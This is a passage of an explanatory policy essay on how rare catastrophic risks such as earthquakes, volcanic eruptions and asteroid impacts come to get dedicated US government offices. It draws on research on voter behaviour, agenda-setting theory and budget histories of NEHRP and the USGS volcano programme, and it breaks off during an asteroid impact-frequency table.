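# How low-probability catastrophic risks come to get dedicated government offices

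## Offices, budgets and why rare disasters seldom get either

A low-probability catastrophic risk is a danger that is unlikely to strike in any given year but would do enormous harm if it did. The usual examples are large earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and severe solar storms, which can knock out power grids and satellites. Several have their own government offices, with a budget and staff who work on little else. NASA, the American space agency, has one for asteroids. Other risks have no such office, and some offices lost their staff within a few years of opening. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to study the dangers of advanced AI.

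To study how governments come to act on such risks, political scientists have looked mostly at natural disasters, where the records are long and the damage is fairly easy to count. Much of their work starts from the question of why governments do little to prepare for disasters when preparation looks like an unusually good use of public money.

### Offices and the money behind them

A dedicated office is a named government unit that has its own staff and works mainly on one risk or one family of risks. This definition excludes general emergency agencies, which handle every kind of flood and fire, and committees of officials who have other jobs and meet twice a year.

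Some dedicated offices are operating programmes, which run instruments, buy vaccines or test AI models themselves. (An operating programme can also exist without a dedicated office, as one task among many in a larger agency.) Others are coordinating offices, small units that align the work of other agencies and run little of their own. A coordinating office may have a dozen staff and a grand title, so the title alone does not distinguish it from an operating programme a hundred times its size.

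In the United States, one law establishes an office and another funds it. An authorisation creates a programme or permits spending on it, but the money comes from an appropriation, normally for one year at a time.

A law can create an office without providing the money to run it. Suppose Congress becomes worried about glacial floods, which happen when the ice or rubble holding back a mountain lake gives way. It passes a Glacial Flood Act, which the president signs. The act sets up an Office of Glacial Flood Safety, orders it to map every dangerous lake in the country within ten years, and authorises $20 million a year for five years. The office still cannot hire anyone until Congress appropriates the money. Later that year the appropriations committees, which have many other programmes to fund, give it $4 million, and the director hires fifteen people and starts mapping. The office gets another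 $4 million the next year but only $500,000 the year after, by which time the director and twelve of the staff have left.

The order to map every lake still stands, but it is now an unfunded mandate, a task that a law gives an agency without enough money to do it. The office still exists on paper, but it has lost its leader, most of its staff and most of its money. Over the three years, Congress authorised $60 million but appropriated only $8.5 million.

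### The arithmetic of a term of office

Appropriators underfund such an office partly because the official who pays for protection against a rare disaster will rarely be the one who benefits from it. Suppose a disaster has the same chance p of striking every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through a four-year term without it is (1 − p)⁴, so the chance that it strikes during the term is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. This is about 3.9% for an annual chance of 1%, and about 0.04% for an annual chance of 1 in 10,000.

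Programmes to prevent rare disasters can struggle to get funding even when everyone involved is reasonable. For example, a programme might cost $10 million a year and prevent $5 billion of losses from a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. On average it would save $50 million a year, five times its cost. But in about 96 of every 100 four-year terms, no disaster would happen. The official who secured the $40 million for that term couldn't point to any losses prevented, while opponents could list everything else the money would have bought.

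If the 1-in-10,000 disaster is a hundred times as destructive, the programme prevents $500 billion in damage and is exactly as good a bargain. But the disaster falls in only about one term out of 2,500, so the political reward for preventing it more or less disappears.

This calculation leaves some things out. Officials can care about people who will live after they leave office, and some enjoy launching programmes. An official who closes one runs a small risk of being in charge when the disaster comes. Some dangers also give warning, so the chance of disaster varies from term to term. These are reasons to expect some offices, but it isn't clear that they would produce enough.

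### Whether voters make up the difference

If voters rewarded politicians for preparing, and not only for how things turned out, officials would have a reason to spend money now on protection against a disaster in somebody else's term. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters do this. They matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for the country's 3,141 counties (less Alaska, which does not report results by county) with records of federal spending and of damage from disasters such as storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county after more federal spending there in the three years before the election. Their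 regressions compare each county with itself over time and control for anything that affected the whole country in a given election.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain, with an estimate that was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Noisy data alone don't explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval in the main specification rules out a reward even a fifth as large as the one for relief.

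Voters rewarded relief spending only when it went to individuals. Relief money given to local governments, for clearing debris and similar work, won no votes either. One possible explanation is that voters reward direct payments, and that preparedness wins no votes because it comes as levees and training courses. Healy and Malhotra could not test this properly, since only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. They did check some other explanations. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and ended within a single presidential term, which should make it clear whom to credit, and they ignored large projects as well as small ones.

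This matters only if preparedness works. In the same data, a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost about $6.7 million, which gives a return of a little over $7 per dollar within one election cycle. Projects such as levees keep protecting people after that, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings. Assuming 4% interest and that projects wear out at 6% a year, they estimated a total return of about $15 per dollar. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

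The $15 is an average over past projects, and the two researchers note that the next project will probably return less. It also reflects fairly ordinary hazards. In 95% of their observations (one county in one election cycle), at least one event had done $50,000 or more of damage, so most of these places had recent experience of some kind of disaster. The data don't measure the return on watching for asteroids. The voting result seems more likely to carry over to such rare risks. If people whose streets flood do not reward flood control, it would be odd for them to reward protection against something nobody alive has seen, though this is an extrapolation.

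### Are the voters irrational?

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, and their paper is part of a wider literature critical of voters. Other researchers had found that voters punish incumbents after droughts and floods, and argued that this must be a mistake because presidents don't cause droughts. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg replied in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018) that it need not be a mistake.

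In the paper's opening example, politicians are either good or bad at the job, and good ones prepare better for hurricanes. Voters think the incumbent is more likely to be good than the challenger. Without a hurricane, they learn nothing new and always re-elect the incumbent. After a hurricane, they can see how well the incumbent prepared, so they keep the good ones and vote out the bad ones. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that hurricanes make incumbents more likely to lose, even though every voter in the example reasoned correctly.

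In the general model, a disaster's effect on an election depends on how it interacts with politicians' competence. If it worsens results by the same amount under good and bad politicians, voters can allow for the damage, and the disaster changes nobody's chances of election. This is the case considered in the older literature. If the disaster instead widens or narrows the gap between good and bad politicians' results, those results become more or less revealing about competence, and incumbents' chances almost always change. More revealing results tend to hurt the chances of an incumbent whom voters rated well above the challenger and help those of one who trails a strong challenger.

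Perhaps only some of this applies to preparedness, but judging that requires looking at what each paper measured.

Healy and Malhotra's result is about how voters respond to spending. In their data, disaster damage had no clear effect on the vote. Ashworth and colleagues leave relief spending out of their model. They note only that voters can also learn something about a politician from relief, so the fact that voters reward it is little evidence for or against their rationality.

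If anything, the hurricane example implies that preparation should win votes once a storm arrives, because that is when voters see it. Healy and Malhotra tested something close to this by checking whether earlier preparedness spending helped the president's party more in places that then suffered damage. They found no sign that it did. The test is weak because the earlier spending dated from the previous election cycle, when the other party had held the White House in two of the four cases. The reply therefore weakens the charge that voters are irrational, but voters still do not appear to reward preparedness.

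Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) models voters who are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. These voters know that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, but they still re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more. If the model is right, better reasoning by voters would not solve the problem, because they still could not see the motives of the politicians spending the money.

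A more hopeful possibility is that voters want prevention but never hear about it. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention first, while 20% chose relief. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors, and raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief, even though the question mentioned higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Actual votes also suggest support for prevention, though the sample is small. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven referendums that state legislatures put to them on disaster preparedness alone, a slightly higher rate than for all referendums proposed by state legislatures.

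These results are compatible with the county data, because survey respondents knew what the governor had spent, while most voters do not know this on election day. A politician might therefore gain from prevention by advertising it. It is unclear whether that would work for a 1-in-10,000 risk, since the surveys covered weather and disease, and people in 2021 already knew that pandemics happen.

### How a problem reaches government

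If elections create so little pressure for these offices, something else must explain the ones that exist. The three main possible explanations come from political science.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon set out a well-known model of policymaking as three largely separate streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists develop and argue over. The politics stream holds elections, interest groups and the national mood. Now and then the streams join in a "window of opportunity", when officials are paying attention to a problem, have a workable proposal and have a motive to adopt it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that statistics about a problem are often not enough to get it noticed. It needs what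 Kingdon called a "little push", which can be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. A change of government can also open a window.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most policy windows close unused, and that a solution has to exist beforehand because attention often moves to another problem before anyone could work one out from scratch. This gives an important role to policy entrepreneurs, who put time and reputation into getting a particular proposal adopted. They often have the proposal first and then wait for a problem to attach it to.

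Under Kingdon's scheme, a risk that has not yet killed anyone can still get an office, but it is hard to foresee when. Deaths are only one of several things that can open a policy window. The scheme does require a finished proposal and someone to promote it. We would therefore expect a plan to circulate among specialists for years and then be adopted quickly, at a moment that depends as much on politics as on any new fact about the danger. Advocates who offer only a warning would probably miss their chances.

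Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, defined one part of this account, the focusing event, precisely enough to test. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Birkland's 1997 definition adds that the event is relatively rare and that its harms fall, or could fall, on a particular place or community. It also includes events that only reveal the possibility of greater harm later. Birkland called them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which will have much effect, and many disasters have little.

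When disasters do affect policy, the effect can be large. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Often, though, one event is not enough. *Idea Emergence Agenda Change, and Learning* (Birkland, Camilleri and Warnement, 2014) describes the loss of two airliners, Pan Am 103 and TWA 800, as dress rehearsals for the changes in aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress could act fast after the attacks because it had already debated many of the measures. Public attention also fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, Healy and Malhotra report, only 2% of the city's voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern, though the two polls did not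 ask quite the same question.

If Birkland is right, a risk with no victims should be neglected for a long time, and any office it gets should be founded soon after a sudden event, such as a near miss or a small version of the feared disaster. Dangers that become apparent only through slowly accumulating evidence should be less likely to get an office. Pandemics are hard to classify. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 did not meet the definition of a focusing event, because it developed over weeks and months and experts had expected something like it. But they allow that an outbreak that escalates fast enough can affect government in much the same way as a sudden disaster.

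In *Reconsidering Policy Design* (1991), Peter May placed policies on a continuum according to the publics involved in them. Pensions, which have millions of recipients and organisations that speak for them, would sit near one end. At the other end are what May called policies without publics, where experts press for action but no organised group of citizens does. Birkland and colleagues argue that some hazards end up there because the subject is very technical, which keeps discussion within a scientific community and makes it hard for outside groups to mobilise. Their main example, like May's, is earthquakes.

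A risk that has killed nobody has no survivors or bereaved families to form a public, so it should sit at the far end of May's continuum. Any office for it will therefore start with experts, many of them probably already working in government or on government grants, and will do what those experts know how to do, which is often research and monitoring. Opposition and support should both be mild, and few voters will complain when appropriations committees look for savings. May's idea explains little about timing, on which Kingdon and Birkland are more specific.

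Birkland's, Kingdon's and May's explanations overlap, and a single case can fit more than one. Birkland built on Kingdon, and a focusing event is one thing that can open Kingdon's policy window. The explanations differ most clearly when an office appears without any sudden event. Birkland's would not predict such an office. Kingdon's would if the government had changed or a well-placed person had taken up a ready-made plan, and May's would if experts had kept asking for it.

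## Earthquakes and volcanoes: programmes built by geologists, 1964 to 2026

Congress created the American earthquake programme in October 1977, thirteen years after the disaster that first led scientists to propose one. In March 1964 a magnitude 9.2 earthquake, the largest on record in the United States, struck southern Alaska and killed 131 people, 122 of them through tsunamis. (The figures are from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program (NEHRP)* (2026), written by Congress's own nonpartisan research staff.)

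Scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal earth-science agency, published more than thirty papers on the earthquake. Some described what had happened, and others recommended how the government should respond to future earthquakes. Another agency, the Coast and Geodetic Survey, also investigated, which led to more proposals. Robert Wallace, a USGS geologist, recalled in a USGS oral history that it then took years of hard argument to settle what a programme should include and how much money it should get.

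The delay was partly due to a fight between the two agencies over control of federal research money. Robert Yeats, a geologist who later received some of that money, describes the outcome in LibreTexts' *The National Earthquake Hazard Reduction Program (NEHRP)*. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) took over the Coast and Geodetic Survey, gave priority to the ocean and, after budget cuts, left earthquakes to the USGS.

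### The promise of prediction

Frank Press, a seismologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did more than any other scientist to get earthquakes onto the federal agenda. In September 1965 a panel he led sent the White House a report on earthquake prediction. The government did not act on its main recommendations at once, but the National Academies credit the report with starting a series of assessments that ran into the 1970s. Many people misread an article Press wrote that year as a promise to predict earthquakes within ten years. The U.S. Geological Survey complains in its history of the programme that this misunderstanding has plagued seismology ever since.

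In February 1971 an earthquake in the San Fernando Valley, on the edge of Los Angeles, killed 64 people and caused more than $500 million in damage. California passed a law the next year to limit building along active faults, followed by one on hospital safety. Members of Congress held hearings and introduced bills (San Fernando Valley Sun, 2021), but took another six years to pass one.

Prediction seemed to work on 4 February 1975, when Chinese authorities evacuated more than a million people around the city of Haicheng about five hours before a damaging earthquake. American scientists could then argue that prediction was within reach and needed only more money. At about the same time, they were worried about the Palmdale Bulge, an apparent swelling of the ground near the San Andreas fault north of Los Angeles, and Congress gave the USGS a special appropriation to study it. The agency passed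 some of the money to universities, which increased the number of earthquake researchers across the country before the programme existed.

The evidence that earthquakes could be predicted was already mixed. In July 1976 an earthquake destroyed another Chinese city, Tangshan, without an official warning. The official death toll was more than 240,000. Congress still made prediction an objective of the Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act, which became law on 7 October 1977.

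In *A challenge to earthquake research*, George Housner attributed the act to the San Fernando earthquake and particularly to the lasting concern of Alan Cranston, a senator from California. Housner was a leading earthquake engineer and so not a detached observer, but the dates support his emphasis on persistence. The act came six years after the earthquake, and somebody had to keep raising the subject in the meantime. By 1977 Press, one of the earliest advocates of federal action, was President Carter's science adviser.

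### Four agencies and one programme

The act, *Public Law 95-124* (1977), gave the president 300 days to name a lead agency and assign each agency a role. It listed ten agencies to involve but authorised money for only two, the USGS and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. Their initial authorisation totalled $55 million. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), founded in 1979, became the lead agency in 1980. In 2004 Congress transferred that role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory.

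The result is the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, or NEHRP. Four agencies now share the work:

| Agency | Main tasks | Money for NEHRP, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| USGS | Runs seismic networks, maps hazards, issues earthquake alerts | $99.7 million |
| NSF | Funds basic research | $50.0 million |
| FEMA | Promotes building codes and preparedness | $8.5 million |
| NIST | Leads the programme, does engineering research for building codes | $5.3 million |

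NIST leads NEHRP but receives about 3% of its money, so the programme as a whole is a coordinating arrangement. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Earthquake / Windstorm Reduction Program* describes it in much the same way. The dedicated office is the USGS's Earthquake Hazards Program, which has the equivalent of 241 full-time staff in 2026.

Earthquake prediction never worked. From 1990 the agencies moved towards mapping hazards, designing stronger buildings and detecting earthquakes that have already begun, and in 2018 Congress deleted prediction from the law. The main replacement is ShakeAlert, which detects the first shaking in California, Oregon and Washington and sends alerts. People further away get a few seconds, sometimes longer, to take cover, and some train systems respond automatically. The less visible work on building codes may matter more. The National Institute of Building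 Sciences estimated in 2019 that seismic rules in codes save $12 for every $1 they cost.

The programme outlasted the promise of prediction that had helped it win support. It probably helped that prediction was only one of several aims, and that the same scientists, instruments and grants could serve the others.

### Money without a current authorisation

The four agencies together had $127.0 million for NEHRP in fiscal 2005, $138.9 million in 2017 and $163.5 million in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. (A US fiscal year starts in the previous October.) Most of the increase came in 2018 and went to the USGS. In 2011 an expert panel recommended more than $300 million a year, far more than the programme has ever received.

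The 2018 law authorised $760.3 million for the programme over the five fiscal years from 2019, but the agencies report having received about $812 million. The extra money went to the USGS, whose budget Congress had been increasing to fund ShakeAlert.

That authorisation ran out on 30 September 2023, but Congress has kept funding the programme without it. The USGS earthquake programme received $92.7 million in fiscal 2025 and $94.9 million in 2026. For 2027 the Trump administration asked for $62.7 million, a cut of about a third. Most of the cut would come from ShakeAlert, because the U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) argued in its budget request that the states that benefit should pay more. The House Appropriations Committee rejected the cut and recommended $95 million, Villafranca (2026) reported in *FY2027 Appropriations Update* for the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society.

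Congress had refused a similar cut the year before, appropriating $200.1 million for all USGS natural-hazard work in fiscal 2026 after the administration requested $136.5 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2027 figure was still undecided in August, when the Senate voted 90–6 for a continuing resolution, a stopgap spending law (Alaska Native News, *Murkowski Releases Statement on Continuing Resolution*, 2026).

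Renewing the authorisation has been slow but hardly controversial. The Senate passed a bill in 2024 that the House never took up, and passed another by unanimous consent in January 2026. In April a group of organisations urged a vote in a letter to the House Science Committee, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers (2026). In July the committee approved its own version, which would run to 2031, by voice vote. Neither bill had become law by the end of September.

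Nobody in this account campaigned against earthquake safety, but the programme lacked urgency. Professional societies supplied some by writing letters. This is roughly what we would expect from May's idea of a policy without a public.

### Why hurricanes waited until 2004

Other natural disasters also kill Americans and wreck cities, but earthquakes got a national programme first. Congress did not create a comparable programme for wind damage until 2004, and it modelled that one on NEHRP. The government had long forecast hurricanes but had no programme to reduce the damage they caused.

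In the 2005 lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland attributed the difference mainly to experts. Seismologists founded their own society in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake. Structural engineering became its own discipline from the 1930s on, and engineers later applied research on nuclear blasts to buildings. When a large earthquake struck, these experts had proposals ready and could explain them to legislators. The professional community working on hurricanes was much smaller and had little presence in Washington before 2004.

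Birkland also compared what witnesses talked about in congressional hearings on earthquakes and hurricanes. Both groups talked mostly about relief when a particular disaster was under discussion. Otherwise, earthquake witnesses turned to NEHRP, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. This suggests that earthquake experts kept pressing for prevention between disasters. It is weaker evidence about why NEHRP was created, since witnesses could hardly discuss a hurricane equivalent that didn't exist.

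The hazards also differ. Forecasters can see a hurricane coming for days, so coastal residents get used to boarding up and leaving. An earthquake comes without warning, which makes it more frightening and leaves stronger buildings as the main protection. Birkland added that engineers can supply much of that protection, whereas reducing hurricane damage depends more on restricting where people build, which is generally unpopular. Large earthquakes have also kept hitting one state, California, which had the capacity to learn from them, while destructive hurricanes were scattered over many states.

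Some of these reasons are more convincing than others. The point about warning is hard to reconcile with 1977, when advocates promoted the programme partly on the hope that warnings would soon be possible. California's 1972 law is an exception to the point about land use, because it restricts building near faults, though only along narrow strips.

The size of the professional community is a better candidate, because the societies existed decades before the federal money. But the money then enlarged the community, as the Palmdale grants had done, so its present size can't be treated as a cause. The gap between the two hazards also shrinks when measured from the event that began the debate. The earthquake act came thirteen years after the Alaska earthquake, and the wind programme came twelve years after Hurricane Andrew devastated part of Florida in 1992. Andrew was the only hurricane that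 Birkland thought had changed state policy as much as the big earthquakes.

Two hazards are too few to show how much each reason contributed. Still, somebody had to keep asking for a programme after the news coverage faded, and for earthquakes those people are easy to name.

### Volcanoes: an old programme that grew after eruptions

The government monitored volcanoes long before one killed many Americans. Thomas Jaggar, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory in 1912 with private money. When the money ran out, the Weather Bureau took over the observatory. The USGS took it over in 1924, less than a month after explosions at Kīlauea killed a bystander. The agency transferred it to the National Park Service during the Depression and got it back in 1948. A Volcano Hazards Program first appeared in the USGS budget in 1968, and the agency's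 director became responsible for issuing eruption warnings under a 1974 disaster law.

These dates come from the National Research Council's *Review of the U.S. Geological Survey's Volcano Hazards Program* (2000). The review nevertheless states that in many ways the modern programme was born on 18 May 1980, when Mount St. Helens in Washington State erupted and killed 57 people. It was the first explosive eruption on the US mainland in more than half a century. The programme's scientists had trained largely in Hawaii, where eruptions tend to be gentler, and did not foresee that the side of the mountain would collapse and release a huge blast. Congress increased the programme's budget substantially, and the USGS opened the Cascades Volcano Observatory nearby.

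The next expansion followed a disaster in Colombia. In November 1985 a fairly small eruption of Nevado del Ruiz melted part of a glacier and sent mudflows down the valleys, killing more than 23,000 people. Chiewphasa's *Kaboom! Volcano Hazards Mitigation as Government Information* recounts that volcanologists had warned the Colombian government, which did not evacuate the area. In 1986 the USGS and the US foreign-aid agency set up the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, a small team that helps foreign governments on request.

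American politicians have little electoral reason to fund a programme for people who cannot vote in their elections, but this one was also useful at home. It gave the team experience of explosive eruptions that Hawaii could not provide, and the reviewers thought this helped make the Alaska Volcano Observatory possible in 1988. In 1989 an airliner flew into ash from Mount Redoubt in Alaska. All four engines failed, and the crew made an emergency landing in Anchorage. The aviation authorities later helped pay for monitoring volcanoes in the Aleutian Islands.

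The USGS and its partners now run five volcano observatories. The Hawaiian one also covers American Samoa, and the Alaskan one also covers the Northern Mariana Islands. The Cascades observatory covers Washington, Oregon and Idaho, and the California observatory covers California and Nevada. The Yellowstone observatory covers Wyoming, Montana, Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico.

The programme's budget has grown less than it seems to have:

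| Fiscal year | Volcano Hazards Program |
|---|---|
| 1999 | $18.8 million |
| 2019 | $42.6 million |
| 2021 | $30.3 million |
| 2022 | $33.3 million |
| 2025 | $37.5 million |
| 2026 | $37.5 million |
| 2027 (request) | $29.5 million |

The 2019 figure, from the Congressional Research Service's *National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System Enacted in the 116th Congress*, is out of line with later years and probably a poor guide to the programme's normal level. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so the 2026 budget buys about as much as the 1999 one did. Staffing has also barely changed, from the equivalent of 135 full-time posts in 1999 to 146 in 2026. The reviewers were already complaining in 2000 that the budget had been flat in real terms since 1990 while the work increased.

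### The early warning system, 2005 to 2026

In 2005 the USGS compared how dangerous each American volcano was with how well the agency was monitoring it, and found that 58 were under-monitored. It proposed a National Volcano Early Warning System to put instruments where the threat was greatest.

In a 2018 update of the ranking, analysts scored each volcano on 15 hazard factors, such as how it tends to erupt, and 9 exposure factors, such as how many people live within reach. They added up each set and multiplied the two totals, so a violent volcano far from people and property can rank below a milder one near a town. Of the 161 volcanoes scored, 18 fell into the highest category, led by Kīlauea. Eos reported in 2019 that scientists were monitoring only three of those 18 well.

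The idea reached Congress because the Federal Aviation Administration, which had been contributing $2.7 million a year to volcano monitoring, stopped after fiscal 2008. In April 2009 Alaska's two senators, Lisa Murkowski and Mark Begich, introduced a bill to set up the warning system. It did not pass. Murkowski tried again in 2011 and kept trying, but over about a decade five bills died in committee.

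Kīlauea was erupting in May 2018. Over several months, the eruption destroyed more than 700 homes and caused about $800 million in damage, but nobody died, in large part because of the observatory's monitoring. The Senate passed Murkowski's latest bill by unanimous consent on 17 May, the day of a big explosion at the summit. The exact date was apparently a coincidence, but news coverage of the eruption may have helped the bill.

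The eruption and a finished proposal got the bill through the Senate in 2018, but the House ran out of time. In January 2019 the bill's supporters put it into a package of more than a hundred measures on public lands and natural resources, which had much wider support than the bill alone. Congress passed the package within two months, and President Trump signed it on 12 March.

The 2019 law ordered the USGS to set up a round-the-clock watch office, a national data centre and a grants programme, and to connect the five observatories' monitoring systems into one. It authorised $55 million over five years, which, unusually, matched the agency's estimate of what this work would cost.

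Congress did not provide money specifically for implementation until fiscal 2022, three years after the law passed. It then gave $2.2 million for the system and another $1.8 million for detecting mudflows at Mount Rainier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning System* (2022). By contrast, after the Kīlauea eruption Congress had quickly provided $73.4 million in emergency money to repair the monitoring network and rebuild the Hawaiian observatory, a third more than the entire five-year authorisation for improving volcano monitoring.

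Some work continued despite small appropriations. The USGS counted $13.5 million of its ordinary 2021 volcano budget as spending on the system's foundations. By 2024 it had switched all its Alaskan monitoring to digital transmission and improved the networks at Kīlauea and in the Cascades. But the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2025) confirms that the agency never received the full $55 million. The USGS warned that some of the 34 volcanoes it had chosen for better monitoring might stay under-monitored.

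The authorisation expired in 2023. On 15 December 2025 the House passed *H.R. 3176* (2025), which would renew it for fiscal 2026 to 2029 without raising the $55 million. It would also authorise $470,000 a year for NOAA's part of the work, such as forecasts of volcanic ash and smog. NOAA had estimated that modernising this work and adding new capabilities would cost about $91 million over five years. The bill went to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee and had not become law by late 2026. A rival Senate bill would authorise $75 million.

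The administration's 2027 request would cut the volcano programme by 21%, and three-quarters of the saving would come from assessments of what particular volcanoes might do. The House committee's plan would cut USGS hazard work as a whole by 7%, which is less than the administration proposes.

The same agency handles earthquakes and volcanoes, and the two fields share much of their science, but Congress gave the earthquake programme more money than it had authorised and the volcano warning system much less. This may be largely because earthquakes threaten more people. About half the US population lives where a damaging earthquake could happen, while the most threatening volcanoes are in five western states. Volcano monitoring also depended heavily on one senator from Alaska.

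### Super-eruptions

The observatories focus mainly on eruptions that could hurt people in the United States. A super-eruption, defined as one of magnitude 8 or more, throws out at least roughly 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Ash would bury the surrounding region, and sulphur high in the atmosphere would block sunlight and cool the whole planet, possibly for years. The worst losses would probably come from failed harvests, many of them in countries far from the volcano.

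Yellowstone is the most famous candidate for an enormous eruption. It has had three, about 2.1 million, 1.3 million and 640,000 years ago. The average gap is (2.1 − 0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.73 million years, which gives an annual chance of about 1 in 730,000. This estimate is rough, because it relies on only two gaps and volcanoes do not erupt on a schedule, but it suggests that the risk is tiny.

The Yellowstone observatory works mainly on dangers more likely than a super-eruption. Across six states, it tracks earthquakes, ground movement and gas, and helps communities plan for emergencies. Hydrothermal explosions, in which underground water flashes into steam and blasts out rock, are a much more common hazard in the park. The warning system's advisory committee has a subcommittee on them, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *NVEWSAC Meeting Agenda* (2026). The observatory's instruments would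 probably pick up signs of a coming super-eruption. Yellowstone is not among the 18 volcanoes in the USGS's highest threat category.

Worldwide, the odds are much less reassuring. The volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, in *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022), drew on traces of past eruptions in polar ice. These suggest that a magnitude 7 eruption happens about once every 625 years and a magnitude 8 one about once every 14,300 years:

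| Eruption anywhere in the world | Chance in a year | Chance in a four-year term |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| Magnitude 8 | 0.007% | 0.03% |

At that rate, the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century is about one in six. The last eruption of that size was Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815. It killed tens of thousands of people nearby, and harvests failed in Europe and North America the following year.

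Cassidy and Mani argued that governments are neglecting the danger of large volcanic eruptions. They estimated that such eruptions are hundreds of times more likely over the next century than asteroid and comet impacts, yet asteroid defence gets hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They found no coordinated effort or large investment aimed at the global effects of an eruption. They wanted better records of past eruptions, more monitoring, and research on how to limit the damage.

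The probabilities are less certain than they look because the ice records sulphur, and a smaller eruption with a lot of sulphur can leave much the same trace as a larger one with less. Sulphur causes most of the cooling, though, so this uncertainty about size matters less. A more serious objection is that nobody knows how to stop an eruption, whereas a spacecraft can push an asteroid off course. An office for global eruptions would have to work largely on food supplies, trade and warnings, which other agencies already handle for other reasons. This weakens the comparison with asteroids, but it doesn't show that those agencies are prepared for several bad harvests at once.

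No US office works solely on eruptions with global effects, and the government's response since 2022 has been modest. In December 2022, Congress used the annual defence law to order the USGS and NOAA to cooperate on volcanic ash and fumes, and to require a general assessment of catastrophic risks, including supervolcanoes. Britain had already added volcanoes to its national risk planning after the Icelandic ash cloud of 2010. The closest thing the United States has to a programme for dangerous eruptions abroad is still the overseas assistance team, which helps foreign governments with monitoring and warnings when they ask. The next magnitude 7 eruption will probably happen outside the United States, and no US agency has the main responsibility for preparing for its effects on the world's food supply.

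## Asteroids: from a 1992 survey proposal to a NASA office

NASA now spends about $300 million a year on defence against asteroids, up from about $1 million in 1997. The scientific case for spending anything dates largely from 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues proposed that a huge impact had killed the dinosaurs. They had found far more iridium than they expected in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction, about 66 million years ago. Iridium is a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Within about a decade, other scientists had identified the crater on the coast of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula.

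The astronomer David Morrison of NASA led much of the later work on the danger to people. In *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, Morrison (2005) thought the most revolutionary part of the Alvarez idea was that such a small body could do so much harm. The object was 10 to 15 km across and had about a billionth of the Earth's mass. If an object that size could redirect evolution, a much smaller one might ruin a year's harvests.

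### How often asteroids hit

The Alvarez team had explained one event, but judging the danger today required knowing how often objects of each size hit the Earth. Scientists can estimate this in two fairly independent ways.

One way to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth is to count craters on the Moon, which has no weather to erase them. Scientists know the age of some of the Moon's plains from rock samples. Dividing the number of craters above a certain size on a plain by the plain's age gives the average rate of impacts there, which scientists then adjust for the Earth's larger area and stronger gravity.

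The other way to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth is to count them. Astronomers search part of the sky, estimate the total number of asteroids, and use their orbits to work out how often a typical one should hit. If about 1,100 asteroids larger than 1 km pass near the Earth, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting it in a given year, one should hit about every 900,000 years. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*, which a committee of scientists wrote for Congress in 2009, gives a similar interval of about 1 million years for craters of the matching size.

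*Prepared Statement By OSTP Director Holdren at a House Hearing* (Holdren, 2013) gives estimates for smaller objects. John Holdren was President Obama's science adviser and ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

| Diameter | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Average interval | Chance in a four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 m | A few tenths | 100 years | 3.9% |
| 45–60 m | 10–20 | 1,000 years | 0.4% |
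| 140 m | 50–500 | 30,000 years | 0.013% |
| 1 km | 20,000–200,000 | 1 million years | 0.0004% |

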